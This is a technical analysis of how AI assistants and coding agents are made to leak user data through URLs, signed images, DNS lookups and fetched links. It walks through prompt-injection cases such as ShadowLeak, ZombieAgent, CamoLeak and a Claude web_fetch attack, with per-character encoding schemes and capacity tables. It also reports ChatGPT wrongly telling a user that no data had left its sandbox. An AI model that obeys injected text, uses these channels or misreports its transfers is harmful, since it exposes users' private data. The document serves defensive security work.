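OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically loads an image or opens a page only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded the full URL. The crawler is a program that goes from page to page on the public web and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. If the crawler hasn't recorded the URL, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

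The crawler had no access to a particular user's account number, so a URL in its records is very unlikely to contain that number unless somebody has already published it.

OpenAI gives two arguments against lists of trusted domains. First, a link can start at a reputable site and redirect to an attacker's server, as Tenable's Bing tracking links did. This argument is weaker when the software enforcing the list checks every address in the redirect chain, as browsers do under CSP. Second, people visit far more sites than any list could cover, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings that users would learn to click through.

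The crawler's list also leads to warnings, because it may not include a page published this morning and does not include shared documents that only people with the link can open. OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often users see the warning or go ahead despite it.

The earlier cases are a stronger reason than redirects to allow exact URLs instead of whole hosts. The Google Form with Superhuman's emails, the Azure address with the API keys and the Bing image search containing a subject line were all URLs that a model had just composed. No crawler could have seen them, so OpenAI's rule would have stopped all three from loading automatically, even if nobody at OpenAI had known that Google Forms accepts answers through a link.

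OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data in the URL itself. A permitted page can still contain false information or a prompt injection.

### From a hidden check to a public index

OpenAI's url_safe check worked differently at first. On the day it appeared in December 2023, Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT displayed nine of them, and he used two to send the word "hi" to his server, as Embrace The Red describes. He suggested that OpenAI limit each answer to one or a few images.

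Researchers then got past url_safe through Azure and through Bing. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that OpenAI added further protections around August 2025, which stopped the attacks, including the Azure route, that Rehberger had presented at a conference in 2024 and on his blog that month.

By then the security firm Radware had found a route that url_safe didn't cover. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if connected, the user's mailbox to write a report. The image check applied to what the user's application displayed, but Deep Research opened pages from OpenAI's own machines. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports no comparable restriction on the addresses it could open. One email with hidden instructions made Deep Research find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and send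 them to Radware's server in a URL. The user saw nothing, and the user's company couldn't have noticed the request because it never crossed the company's network.

Radware's first versions of the email failed because the model refused or left out the personal data, but the final version worked every time in its tests. OpenAI later published part of an email with the same wording and put its success rate at 50% in testing. The two companies may have tested different variants. Radware reported the fault on 18 June 2025 and found in early August that the attack no longer worked. OpenAI acknowledged the fault on 3 September.

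OpenAI's remedy was an exact-URL rule. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT could now open a URL only as someone had provided it, without adding anything. But that person could be the attacker.

On 26 September, Radware's Zvika Babo reported an attack that complies with this rule. In the attack, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a malicious email contains a ready-made URL for every letter and digit. The agent leaks the data one character at a time by opening the URLs that spell it out, without altering any of them. OpenAI fixed this on 16 December. According to a January 2026 press report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT then opened a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it. OpenAI published its post on the crawler six weeks after the fix.

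OpenAI published the technical details in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT treats addresses the crawler has found as safe and any new address it composes as unsafe. As Rehberger understands it, an address the user types also counts as safe for the rest of that chat. OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that an attacker can still use one URL per character if all of those URLs are in the index. Rehberger expects that anyone with a fairly large blog already has 36 indexed pages.

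He calls the new rule a significant improvement, but doubts that every developer at OpenAI will know about it and use it. Deep Research had been an example of that problem. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says that the mechanism, by then called Safe Url, also covers Deep Research and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. It adds that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses.

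### How much information a choice of URLs can carry

An attacker with 36 ordinary pages in the public index can assign one to each letter and digit, as Tenable did with its Bing links, so that the choice of permitted URLs spells out a message.

If N URLs are available and the assistant makes k requests in a known order, there are N^k possible sequences, so the requests can carry at most k·log2(N) bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 36 URLs, each request carries up to 5.17 bits.

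A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits. With 36 allowed URLs, three requests can form only 46,656 different sequences, but four can form 1,679,616, enough to cover every code. With 1,000 URLs, two requests are enough. An attacker could have sent the code in seven requests using only the nine pictures that passed OpenAI's first check.

| What the attacker's log shows | Permitted URLs | Requests needed for a six-digit code | Possible messages |
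|---|---|---|---|
| Order and repeats | 9 | 7 | 4,782,969 |
| Order and repeats | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| Order and repeats | 36 | 4 | 1,679,616 |
| Order and repeats | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Order, but no URL may repeat | 36 | 4 | 1,413,720 |
| No order, and no URL may repeat | 36 | 6 | 1,947,792 |
| The same, with a separate URL for each digit in each position | 60 | 6 | 1,000,000 |

The sixth row is the number of ways to choose six different URLs out of 36, ignoring order. Five URLs would give 376,992 combinations, which is too few. So the attacker needs only two extra requests if repeats are forbidden and the order is scrambled.

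An attacker probably wouldn't use the most compact scheme. To send a decimal code in four requests, the model has to convert it into base 36, and it might get the arithmetic wrong. With ten URLs, it only has to request the one for each digit in turn. The last row uses a method from Radware's attack, in which each URL stands for a character and its position, so the requests can arrive in any order and the model still has no arithmetic to do.

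An exact-URL rule limits large leaks far more than small ones. A 250-character address that the model composes itself could carry nearly 1,300 bits using only lowercase letters and digits. Sending the same amount through 36 fixed URLs would take about 250 requests, so copying a mailbox this way would take a very long time. But a login code takes only a few requests, and a single request can reveal whether the user's mail mentions a pregnancy or a job offer.

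### Signed image addresses on GitHub

The CSP for Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for programmers, allowed images only from hosts that GitHub owns. One of these was GitHub's image proxy, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. GitHub adds the signature when it processes a page containing an external image. The model can't sign addresses, so the proxy rejects any address the model composes.

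In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security got around this by collecting the signatures in advance. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how he used a public GitHub feature, which processes text for anyone, to get GitHub to sign one address on his server for each letter and symbol. He then hid instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot displayed a series of the signed images, each a single transparent pixel. GitHub's proxy fetched them from Mayraz's server in the order that spelled out the private text.

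Copilot had the same permissions as the person using it, so it could read that person's private projects. In his tests, Mayraz extracted the description of an unpatched security flaw and the results of a search for Amazon access keys.

Mayraz had GitHub's signatures before Copilot was involved, so they didn't depend on the model, but the addresses still came from an attacker. To close the gap, GitHub would also have had to reject any signature in Copilot's answers that an outsider had requested.

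The proxy also didn't require an exact match. Mayraz had Copilot add a random number to the end of each signed address so that repeated letters wouldn't be loaded from a cache, and the proxy still accepted the addresses.

GitHub disabled all images in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August 2025. This ended the leak through images, but not another version Mayraz demonstrated, which required the user to click a link. Disabling images also doesn't stop hidden text from steering the answers other users get, which SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* lists among the flaw's effects.

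Legit Security rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. News coverage began on 8 October. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, includes one assessment that counts the case as realised harm, although Legit Security describes only its own tests.

### URLs that Claude may copy but not compose

Claude opens pages with a tool called web_fetch, which Anthropic offered to developers in September 2025. Claude may not construct URLs and may fetch only those that have already appeared in the conversation (Willison, 2025), so the rule doesn't need an index of the web.

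According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, as it stood before a change in July 2026, the tool accepted URLs from the user's messages, from the results of tools that the developer runs, and from earlier searches and fetches. It didn't accept URLs from code that Claude had run in Anthropic's sandbox, since Claude could otherwise have used a program to compose a URL and then copied it. Anthropic still warned of a "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

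This rule takes fewer resources than OpenAI's and handles new pages better, because a user can paste an address that no crawler has visited. Its weakness is that a conversation also contains text written by strangers.

Ayush Paul demonstrated this in July 2026 with a website for an invented coffee shop. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's chat application remembers facts about its users from earlier conversations. When Claude fetched Paul's site, text on the page claimed that Claude had to identify its user by following links letter by letter. Claude followed nested links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Every link came from a page that Claude had already fetched, so the rule permitted it. Paul showed that text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing unusual.

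Willison, who had admired the design, describes the rule as allowing only URLs from the user and from search results. He calls the exception for links in fetched pages a loophole. But the documentation listed that exception, so the published rule was already weaker than he describes.

Paul's site could also create the next set of links after each visit. The attacker then wouldn't need to get pages into an index beforehand or ever reuse a URL, which would make the attack easier than one that uses a fixed alphabet, as ZombieAgent does.

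Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting web_fetch follow links in the pages it fetches. It said it didn't pay Paul a reward because it had already found the problem itself. With this change, Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless a search returns the chapter or the user pastes in its address.

dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, argues that Anthropic closed one channel and left the condition behind it in place, since every request to read a page still sends its path to the server. After the fix, an attacker has to get a set of pages into Claude's search results, which takes preparation and may not work every time.

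Developers who build their own assistants on Claude may face an easier attack. Under the documented rule, an email that a developer's own tool passes to Claude is a tool result, so any links in it would count as permitted, including a list like the one in ZombieAgent's email. The fix that Willison describes applies only to links in fetched pages.

| Rule | Which URLs load automatically | How an attacker gets a URL accepted |
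|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT after ShadowLeak | Any URL exactly as provided | Put it in an email |
| ChatGPT's public index | Those the crawler has seen, or the user has typed | Publish a page and wait for the crawler |
| GitHub's image proxy | Those with GitHub's signature | Have GitHub process text that contains the image |
| Claude's web_fetch before July 2026 | Those already in the conversation | Put a link on any page that Claude opens |
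| Claude's web_fetch since then | The same, except links in fetched pages | Get pages into the search results |

### Slowing down what remains

Caching makes the channel less reliable. A browser that has just loaded an image often reuses its stored copy, so a second request for the same letter never reaches the attacker's server. Images may also arrive out of order. Embrace The Red suggests that OpenAI limit repeated requests further by caching each response for a few minutes or preventing an agent from visiting the same full URL twice in one session.

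A ban on repeats limits the total size of a leak. If the order of requests is also lost, the attacker learns only whether the assistant requested each URL, which is one bit per URL. An attacker with 36 URLs can get at most 36 bits per session, or about seven letters and digits. With 1,000 URLs, the limit is 1,000 bits, or about 190 letters and digits, and Rehberger thinks an attacker could prepare thousands. The limit also resets with each new session, and ZombieAgent could store instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak more data in every later chat.

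A rate limit reduces k, the number of requests. Anthropic lets developers limit the fetches in each call to its service but sets no limit by default, and its sample code allows five. Five ordered requests to 36 URLs can still encode about 60 million different messages, more than enough for a login code. With a limit of one fetch per call and 1,000 allowed URLs, leaking the login code would take two calls. A low limit does protect longer texts, but it also prevents the assistant from comparing a dozen articles for its user.

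The model's mistakes also reduce the capacity. If it picks the right URL 95% of the time, independently on each request, it gets four in a row right 81% of the time but twenty in a row only 36% of the time. This protects a login code, which is useless with one wrong digit, more than a name, which is still readable with one wrong letter. The attacker can have the model send everything twice to catch errors, but that doubles the number of requests. Better models will presumably make fewer mistakes, so a developer shouldn't count on these mistakes as a defence.

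Warnings don't help with this channel, because a URL in the public index loads without one. When a model composes a new address, OpenAI now shows users the information that ChatGPT would send and asks them to confirm. This helps, though users might not have recognised the encoded data in ShadowLeak's URL.

Developers can also combine an exact-URL rule with a list of hosts, using web_fetch's setting for permitted domains. Each rule blocks much of what the other misses. The host list blocks requests to the attacker's own server, and the ban on composed URLs stops an injection from putting stolen text into a request to a listed host. An attacker would then need a set of existing pages on a listed host and a way to see which of them Claude had opened. Rented storage on a shared domain would provide both. Developers can easily allow such storage by mistake, because an entry for a domain in Anthropic's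 setting covers all its subdomains even without a wildcard.

To close the channel completely, the assistant's vendor has to ensure that no request to an outside server depends on what the assistant has read. A vendor could do this by answering from copies of pages that its crawler saved earlier. The attacker's log would then show the crawler's visit but nothing about the user. However, the copies might be out of date, and pages the crawler never saved would be unavailable. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode partly takes this approach.

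## Limiting every connection of a page or an embedded app

CSP ignores the query string of a URL, so exact-URL rules have depended on the assistant application or its server. Since August 2026, Chrome can also enforce them through a second header, Connection-Allowlist, which applies a single list to images, fonts, clicked links and almost everything else that makes a page contact another machine.

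### One list in one header

For the assistant at assistant.example.com, the header could read:

```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://pictures.example.net/spring/*"); report-to=security
```

The parentheses enclose the permitted destinations. The token response-origin stands for the page's own origin, as 'self' does in a CSP. The other entries are URL patterns, a standard notation in which an asterisk matches any text, so one pattern can cover many addresses. The parameter after the semicolon specifies where the browser reports violations.

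A pattern that names only a scheme and a host covers every path on that host, and a pattern that ends at the path allows any query. A pattern can also include the query. For example, "https://pictures.example.net/spring/banner.png?size=large" matches only that exact address, so the browser would refuse a request for the same picture with an account number added to the address.

The notation also makes it easy to write an entry that is too broad. West gives a sample entry that matches the subdomains of any domain named "example" with any ending, such as .com or .net. If a company writes its own name this way, the entry allows every ending, and an attacker can get past the allowlist by registering the name with an ending the company hasn't bought.

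Under the draft, the browser skips entries it can't interpret, which leaves the list stricter than the developer intended. Forgetting the parentheses is worse, because the browser then finds no list and applies no limit. Chrome shows such mistakes in its developer tools. If a server sends several lists, the browser uses only the first, whereas it enforces every CSP it receives. A company can therefore tighten a CSP by adding a second, stricter one at the edge of its network, but adding a second allowlist there has no effect.

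### What the browser checks and what it refuses outright

The browser compares each address with the patterns and connects only if one matches. A DNS lookup involves only a host name, so for lookups the browser checks just the host part of each pattern. The example list therefore permits a lookup of pictures.example.net, even though it covers only one folder there, and blocks lookups of any name under attacker.example. This closes the leak that Van Acker and colleagues found in 2016, in which a link could make a browser look up a name containing private data without anyone clicking it. A wildcard such as https://*.storage.example.net partly reopens the leak, because the browser will look up any name under that domain, and the storage company can normally read those names.

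An allowlist doesn't suit WebRTC connections, because the two browsers in a call discover each other's network addresses as they connect. Chrome's developers chose a single switch for all WebRTC connections instead, as Andrew Verge explains in a note that Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 59539* reproduces. WebRTC is off unless the header contains webrtc=allow. Chrome stops the page from creating the connection, and a separate part of the browser also refuses to carry one, in case an attacker has taken over the process that runs the page.

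The browser also blocks redirects by default, even from one listed address to another. West wanted to avoid CSP's redirect check because it has the side effect of letting a hostile page learn something about other websites. Scott Helme, who works on Report URI, a service that collects violation reports from browsers, gives the simpler reason that the server receiving a request decides where it goes next.

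A developer can lift the ban on redirects with redirects=allow. West considered finer controls, such as marking individual entries that may redirect or permitting redirects only to listed targets, but Chromium (2025), the open-source code behind Chrome, has one setting for the whole list. Report URI's *Connection Allowlist* warns that without the ban, any allowed origin can be used to reach a disallowed one. A developer who lifts the ban should therefore keep an image list in the CSP, since CSP still checks the host at every step of a redirect.

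### Why its authors didn't extend CSP

West has three objections to using CSP for this purpose. First, CSP lets developers limit each type of request separately, but data that leaks through a font request does as much harm as data that leaks through an image request. Microsoft's preview of HTML pages in Copilot left such a gap when it removed images but let a stylesheet load a font. Second, West finds CSP's notation for hosts too coarse, which leads to very long headers. Third, CSP doesn't cover some kinds of connection, including DNS prefetching and WebRTC.

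The first objection is only partly convincing. A developer who sets only default-src already has one list for images, fonts, scripts and frames. Separate lists for each type are also useful, because an assistant may need images from a host whose scripts it should never run. The third objection is much stronger, since no combination of CSP directives stops a clicked link from opening an attacker's site.

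The two headers can work together. If a page has both, a request must satisfy both.

### The same page under each header

The table compares the Connection-Allowlist above with the earlier example CSP, which allowed images from the page's own origin and from /spring/ on the picture host and limited everything else to the page's own origin.

| Request | CSP alone | Connection-Allowlist alone |
|---|---|---|
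| Picture from the application's own server | Sent | Sent |
| Picture under /spring/ | Sent | Sent |
| The same picture with an account number in the query | Sent | Sent |
| Picture under /summer/ | Blocked | Blocked |
| Picture on attacker.example | Blocked | Blocked |
| A /spring/ address that redirects to /summer/ | Both requests sent | Second request blocked |
| Script from /spring/ on the picture host | Blocked | Sent |
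| Form submitted to attacker.example | Sent | Blocked |
| Clicked link to attacker.example | Sent | Blocked |
| Clicked link to a news article that the answer cites | Sent | Blocked |
| DNS prefetch for a name under attacker.example | Sent | Blocked |
| WebRTC connection | Allowed | Blocked |
| Attacker's address that the user pastes into the address bar | Sent | Sent |

Browser makers share a set of tests for whether a browser blocks a page's connections to unlisted servers. In one file of Mozilla's copy, the page tries to send the word "leaked" to an unlisted server through a form, an embedded object, a background picture, a video's preview image and several other elements. The browser passes if the word doesn't arrive within two seconds. Another test clicks a link that opens in a new tab, and the browser passes if the navigation fails.

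For assistants, the most important connections to limit are those made when a user clicks a link. PromptArmor's attack on Slack's AI search depended on a user clicking a fake login link, and the Connection-Allowlist header would have blocked the resulting navigation. An attacker could instead ask the user to copy the address and paste it into the address bar. Sharma (2026), in *[Connection-Allowlist] Enforce network restrictions on navigations*, describes a change to Chrome that checks navigations started by the page but not those from the address bar. But fewer people would comply, because a request to copy and paste a long address looks stranger than a link.

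CSP is stricter only for the script. Connection-Allowlist can't allow a host for pictures only, so each entry allows a host for every purpose.

### Links, sign-ins and the cost of a strict list

Many ordinary links redirect, for instance from an old address to a new one or from a document to a login page. Under the shared tests, a redirected navigation should fail even when it stays on one listed site. A company that lists its own document server may therefore find that some links to its documents no longer open. The company can allow all redirects or replace the links with their final addresses.

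An allowlist can also break sign-in through FedCM, a browser feature that lets people log in to one site with an account from another company, the identity provider. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that sign-in may fail unless the site lists the provider's addresses, and suggests an entry that covers everything on the provider's host. The page can then request images from that host as well. If the host also serves forms or programs that anyone can create, the entry opens the same kind of route through which Superhuman's emails leaked.

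West foresaw trouble with navigation, because sign-in and payment pages pass users between hosts that a developer can't easily predict. He suggested that navigation might need its own setting, but Chromium's code has none. An assistant that cites pages from all over the web needs a short list of hosts for images and a very long one for links, and this header allows only one list. If the developer allows every host so that the links work, the header no longer protects against image leaks, leaving only the CSP to prevent them.

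If a Connection-Allowlist blocks outside links on the answer page, the application can route them through a confirmation page on its own server. The answer page may open the confirmation page because both have the same origin. The confirmation page shows the full address, or checks it against an index as OpenAI does, and contains a link to the outside site. It must be served without a Connection-Allowlist of its own. The user has to click twice, because the browser would block a redirect to the outside site.

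An internal assistant that links only to company documents doesn't need any of this.

### Status in Chrome and other browsers

The header's specification is still an unofficial draft, published by a W3C community group for early proposals. It is not a W3C standard or on track to become one. In November, West (2025) asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web designs, to review the draft.

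Chrome's developers planned a public trial of Connection Allowlists for versions 147 to 150, then moved it to versions 148 to 151. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced the trial on 16 April. During a trial, the feature works for a site's visitors only if the site has registered. It did not cover some kinds of connection at first, including WebRTC, but the developers added them during the trial. Microsoft ran its own trial, which expired on 8 September.

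Google released the feature to everyone in Chrome 152 on 25 August 2026. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 152* (2026) lists Android, ChromeOS, Linux, macOS and Windows, but not the iPhone.

Mozilla and Apple have not said whether they will follow. In February, West (2026) wrote that neither had formally answered his requests for a position, though he had found conversations with people from both companies productive. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026), published in March, recorded "No signal" for both Firefox's engine and Safari's. When Mozilla imported a batch of the shared tests, Firefox failed most of them, as expected of a browser that doesn't implement the header. According to Report URI's documentation, updated after the release, other browsers ignore the header.

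A developer can't tell every user to switch to Chrome, so the application still needs a list of allowed image sources in its CSP and a check on its own answers. For now, the new header adds protection for some users.

### Ways around the list

A Connection-Allowlist applies to one page, not a whole website. If a script in the restricted page can reach another page on the same origin with a looser list, such as a page that frames it or one it opens in a new window, the script can send data from there. West recommends sandboxing the restricted page, which makes the browser treat it as if it came from a different origin. A confirmation page for links has this weakness because it shares an origin with the answers and has no list. The confirmation page is safe only if no injected script can run on the answer page.

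Websites can also install a service worker, a script that runs in the background and can answer requests on behalf of the site's pages. The worker follows its own list, so a page with a strict list could pass data to a worker with a loose one. The worker's list can also be strict, but it must include every destination that any page it serves may contact.

The header does not restrict the messages that pages in different frames or windows can send each other through the browser, which West admits may surprise developers. The proposal also does not cover side channels, in which one page uses up memory or network connections in a pattern that another page can measure. West thinks a list of addresses is a poor tool for preventing this. Helme's claim that any outbound connection from the page is in scope is accurate for ordinary connections, but it would mislead a developer who read it as covering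 every way data can leave.

Toreini (2026), reviewing the proposal for the Technical Architecture Group, asked about violation reports, which contain the blocked address. If an attacker received these reports, a page could send out data by requesting forbidden addresses. West replied that the attacker would need control of the server's response headers, which the proposal doesn't defend against. West is right, though the reports can still give stolen data to whoever collects them, as CSP reports can. Report URI stores one report in ten by default to limit the volume.

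The header does not control what an allowed host does with a request. If Copilot's page had allowed all of bing.com in a Connection-Allowlist, SearchLeak's image search would still have worked. URL patterns can reduce the problem. For example, an entry for https://docs.google.com/document/* excludes Google Forms, which is on the same host. Redirects can bypass a path restriction in a CSP but not this one, because Chrome blocks them by default under the new header.

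### Apps that declare their own destinations

Toreini also asked whether average developers wanted the header. West answered that the people who now ask for it mostly want to contain untrusted content generated by agents, and he gave OpenAI's Apps SDK as an example. The Apps SDK is a toolkit for building apps that appear inside a ChatGPT conversation. MCP Apps does much the same for other assistants. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside servers. In both, an outside server supplies a small web page, and the assistant application displays it. For example, a hotel's server might send a booking calendar instead of a paragraph of prices.

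A page or embedded app, unlike a Markdown image, runs scripts that somebody else wrote. The assistant's application therefore displays it in a sandboxed frame with a separate origin, where the scripts can't read the rest of the conversation. The frame and the application communicate through messages.

The server also declares which domains its app needs. Both designs separate the domains with which the app's scripts may exchange data from those that supply pictures, styles and other files. The application converts these declarations into a CSP for the frame. If the hotel's server declares one domain of each kind, the part of the policy that governs data and pictures would be:

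```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; connect-src https://api.hotel.example; img-src https://pictures.hotel.example
```

The hotel app's developer wrote the list that limits the app's connections. The list is useful if the developer is honest. A guest's review might contain hostile code that the calendar fails to filter out, or an attacker might tamper with a library that the app uses. The injected script would try to reach the attacker's server, but the browser would block the connection because that server isn't on the list.

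A dishonest developer would list their own server in the allowlist. They may not need to, because the app's server receives data before the frame exists. To show a calendar, for example, the model first calls the server's tool with the dates and perhaps the guest's name. If an injection gets the model to add an account number to that call, the number reaches the server before any policy on the frame can apply.

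An app can also send data out through its frame's messages, by asking the application to call a tool on the app's server. Even an app with no permitted domains can therefore send data to its server, unless the application checks those calls or asks the user about them.

### Who can refuse an entry

MCP Apps lets the application tighten a declared list but not add to it. Suppose the hotel's server also declares stats.example, which counts visitors, and https://*.storage.example.net, where it keeps photographs. The application can drop stats.example without affecting the calendar, but if it drops the storage address, the photographs disappear. The developer could replace the wildcard with the hotel's own storage space, but the software that builds the header can't arrange that change with the developer.

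| Who decides | What they can refuse | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant application | Any declared domain, a call that the app requests, or the whole app | What a permitted server does with the data it receives |
| A reviewer | A list that is broader than the app's purpose requires | A list that changes after the review |
| The user or an administrator | Connecting the app, or approving a particular tool call | Which domains the app needs in order to work |

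A reviewer can ask the hotel why a booking calendar needs a visitor counter. But the server sends the list with the page, so it could add domains later. The review protects users only if the application stores the approved list and rejects any domain added afterward. Even then, api.hotel.example can pass on everything it receives, just as Bing's servers fetched Varonis's address.

Users can't easily judge a list of host names. If asked to approve *.storage.example.net, they would mostly click through without knowing whether it is safe. They can, however, sensibly decide whether they want a hotel's app to see their messages, and an administrator can make that decision for a whole company.

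The application also has to account for connections that CSP misses. Scripts in the frame can open WebRTC connections unless the policy forbids them, and they may be able to navigate the frame to another address with data in its query. An application that serves the frame from its own server could send a Connection-Allowlist built from the same declared domains, which would block both routes in Chrome. Chrome's announcement of the trial suggests a similar use for Sheets Canvas, a Google feature that runs generated code.

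### When the surrounding page sets the limit

A frame can contain other frames. The hotel app might embed a map from partner.example, whose page arrives with its own headers. The hotel's CSP can control whether that page loads, but not where it connects afterward. If the app passed a guest's details to the map in a message, the map could send them anywhere.

Maslen, in *Intent to Prototype*, describes Microsoft's plan to close this gap with embedded enforcement, which lets a page set a Connection-Allowlist for whatever it embeds. The embedding page writes the limit into the frame's HTML:

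```
<iframe connectionAllowlist='(response-origin "https://api.hotel.example/*")' src="https://partner.example/map">
```

When the browser requests the map, it sends this requirement to the partner's server. It displays the map only if the partner accepts, and otherwise leaves the frame empty. The partner can accept by sending a list of its own that is at least as strict, or by sending a header that lets the hotel's page set the limit. A page that comes from no server, such as one written directly into the surrounding HTML, counts as having accepted.

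The limit also applies to frames inside the map and to its background scripts, and none of them can loosen it. The browser checks again whenever the frame moves to another address.

Chromium compares the two lists as text, which is safe but can reject a list that is stricter than required. If the embedding page requires https://*.hotel.example and the map's own list has https://pictures.hotel.example, the comparison fails because the entries don't match, even though the map's list is narrower. The partner must then copy the wildcard or accept the limit through the header.

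The partner has to consent to the embedding page's rules, because otherwise a hostile page could embed a bank's website and cut it off from the servers it uses to detect fraud.

With domain declarations, the app's developer proposes a list and the application may shorten it. Under embedded enforcement, the surrounding page sets its limit first, and content that won't accept it doesn't load. This suits a company that wants to restrict every app its staff use to hosts its security team has already audited. The application could still honour each app's declared domains within that limit.

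An assistant application doesn't need the partner's consent for the outermost frame, because it serves the app's page itself and can attach any headers. Embedded enforcement would help with apps written directly into the surrounding page, which can't carry headers, and with more deeply nested frames. But existing maps, video players and payment forms don't send the required header, so most would fail to load until their operators added it. Microsoft has announced only that it intends to build a prototype, without naming a Chrome version. The design copies an older mechanism that does the same for CSP. Maslen says browsers already ship that older mechanism.

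## Host allowlists for agents that run code

A Connection-Allowlist or a CSP limits what a web page can contact, but a coding agent runs commands that can open network connections without a browser. Developers therefore run these commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. All of the sandbox's network traffic must pass through an egress proxy, a program that applies the allowlist.

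### One way out of the sandbox

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in her company's private code. The agent downloads the libraries the project needs, runs the tests and reads a bug report from a stranger. The report contains an injected instruction to send the project's configuration file to attacker.example.

When a programmer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the agent's commands have no direct route to the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, each command on Linux runs in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking with no outside connection. On macOS, the operating system blocks all connections except those to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, so commands can't change its rules. Claude Code gives commands the proxy's address through environment variables, settings that most download tools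 read when they start.

To make an HTTPS request, the tool sends the proxy a request to open a connection to a named host, such as packages.example.org. The proxy compares that name with its list. If the name is there, the proxy connects and then passes encrypted data back and forth without decrypting it, so it can check the host but not the path, the query or the contents.

Suppose the list contains only packages.example.org and github.com.

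| What a command tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Download a library from packages.example.org | The proxy connects |
| Upload a file to attacker.example | The proxy refuses, or Claude Code asks the user |
| Connect to attacker.example without using the proxy | The connection fails, because there is no route |
| Look up a name under attacker.example | The lookup fails |
| Contact packages.example.org after its owner has pointed that name at the programmer's own computer | The proxy refuses |
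| Upload a file to a stranger's account on github.com | The proxy connects |

After a host's name passes the allowlist, the proxy looks up its IP address itself and refuses to connect if the name leads only to a local address. This matters because the owner of a listed domain can point it at any address, including one where many cloud computers provide credentials to the programs running on them. Claude Code added this check in version 2.1.284.

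Under this design, programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers and plain ssh (a tool for logging in to other computers), can't connect even to a listed host. The programmer can exempt such a program from the sandbox, but then it runs with all of her access and no network limit.

### A sandbox that still answered DNS lookups

ChatGPT runs Python code in a sandbox when a user asks it to analyse a file. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from that sandbox but not DNS lookups. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how code in the sandbox could leak private text by putting it into a host name under the researchers' domain and looking up that name, which delivered the text to their DNS server.

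Van Acker and colleagues measured this weakness in browsers in 2016, but a program can use it on a much larger scale. A host name can have up to 253 characters. If 220 of them encode five bits each, one lookup carries about 137 bytes, so a page of 3,000 characters needs about 22 lookups.

Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's assessment. ChatGPT normally shows a dialog with the destination and the data before a custom version sends data to an outside service, but none appeared here. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. Check Point says the model assumed the sandbox couldn't send anything out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer.

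The replies to the lookups could carry data too. The researchers used them to send commands into the sandbox and got the results back the same way, outside the conversation and its safety checks.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone exploited the fault. Check Point published its findings on 30 March but doesn't say how the fix works. In general, a developer can give the sandbox no DNS at all, as Claude Code does, or a DNS server that answers only for listed names.

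Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a guide to the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, lists a setting that lets the agent's proxy carry UDP, the protocol that most DNS lookups use. A developer who turns on this setting and adds a public DNS server to the allowlist would probably let code in the sandbox leak data through DNS lookups, a route that OpenAI closed in ChatGPT.

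### A test with 480 runs

Experiments on how well an allowlist contains an agent are rare. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report one from eBay in *Silent Egress*. They built an agent that could make web requests, put an invented secret in its context, and asked it to summarise a web page containing an injection. They varied the injection's position on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the injection asked for the secret in one request or split over four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

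The agent sent data to the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). It did so in 238 of 240 runs when the injection called for one request and in 185 of 240 when it called for four, because the model often lost track of the longer instructions. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer gave no sign of the leak. In another 120 runs on harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

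The researchers then took one combination that always leaked and added defences to it, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 17 | 17 |
| Host allowlist | 30 | 0 |

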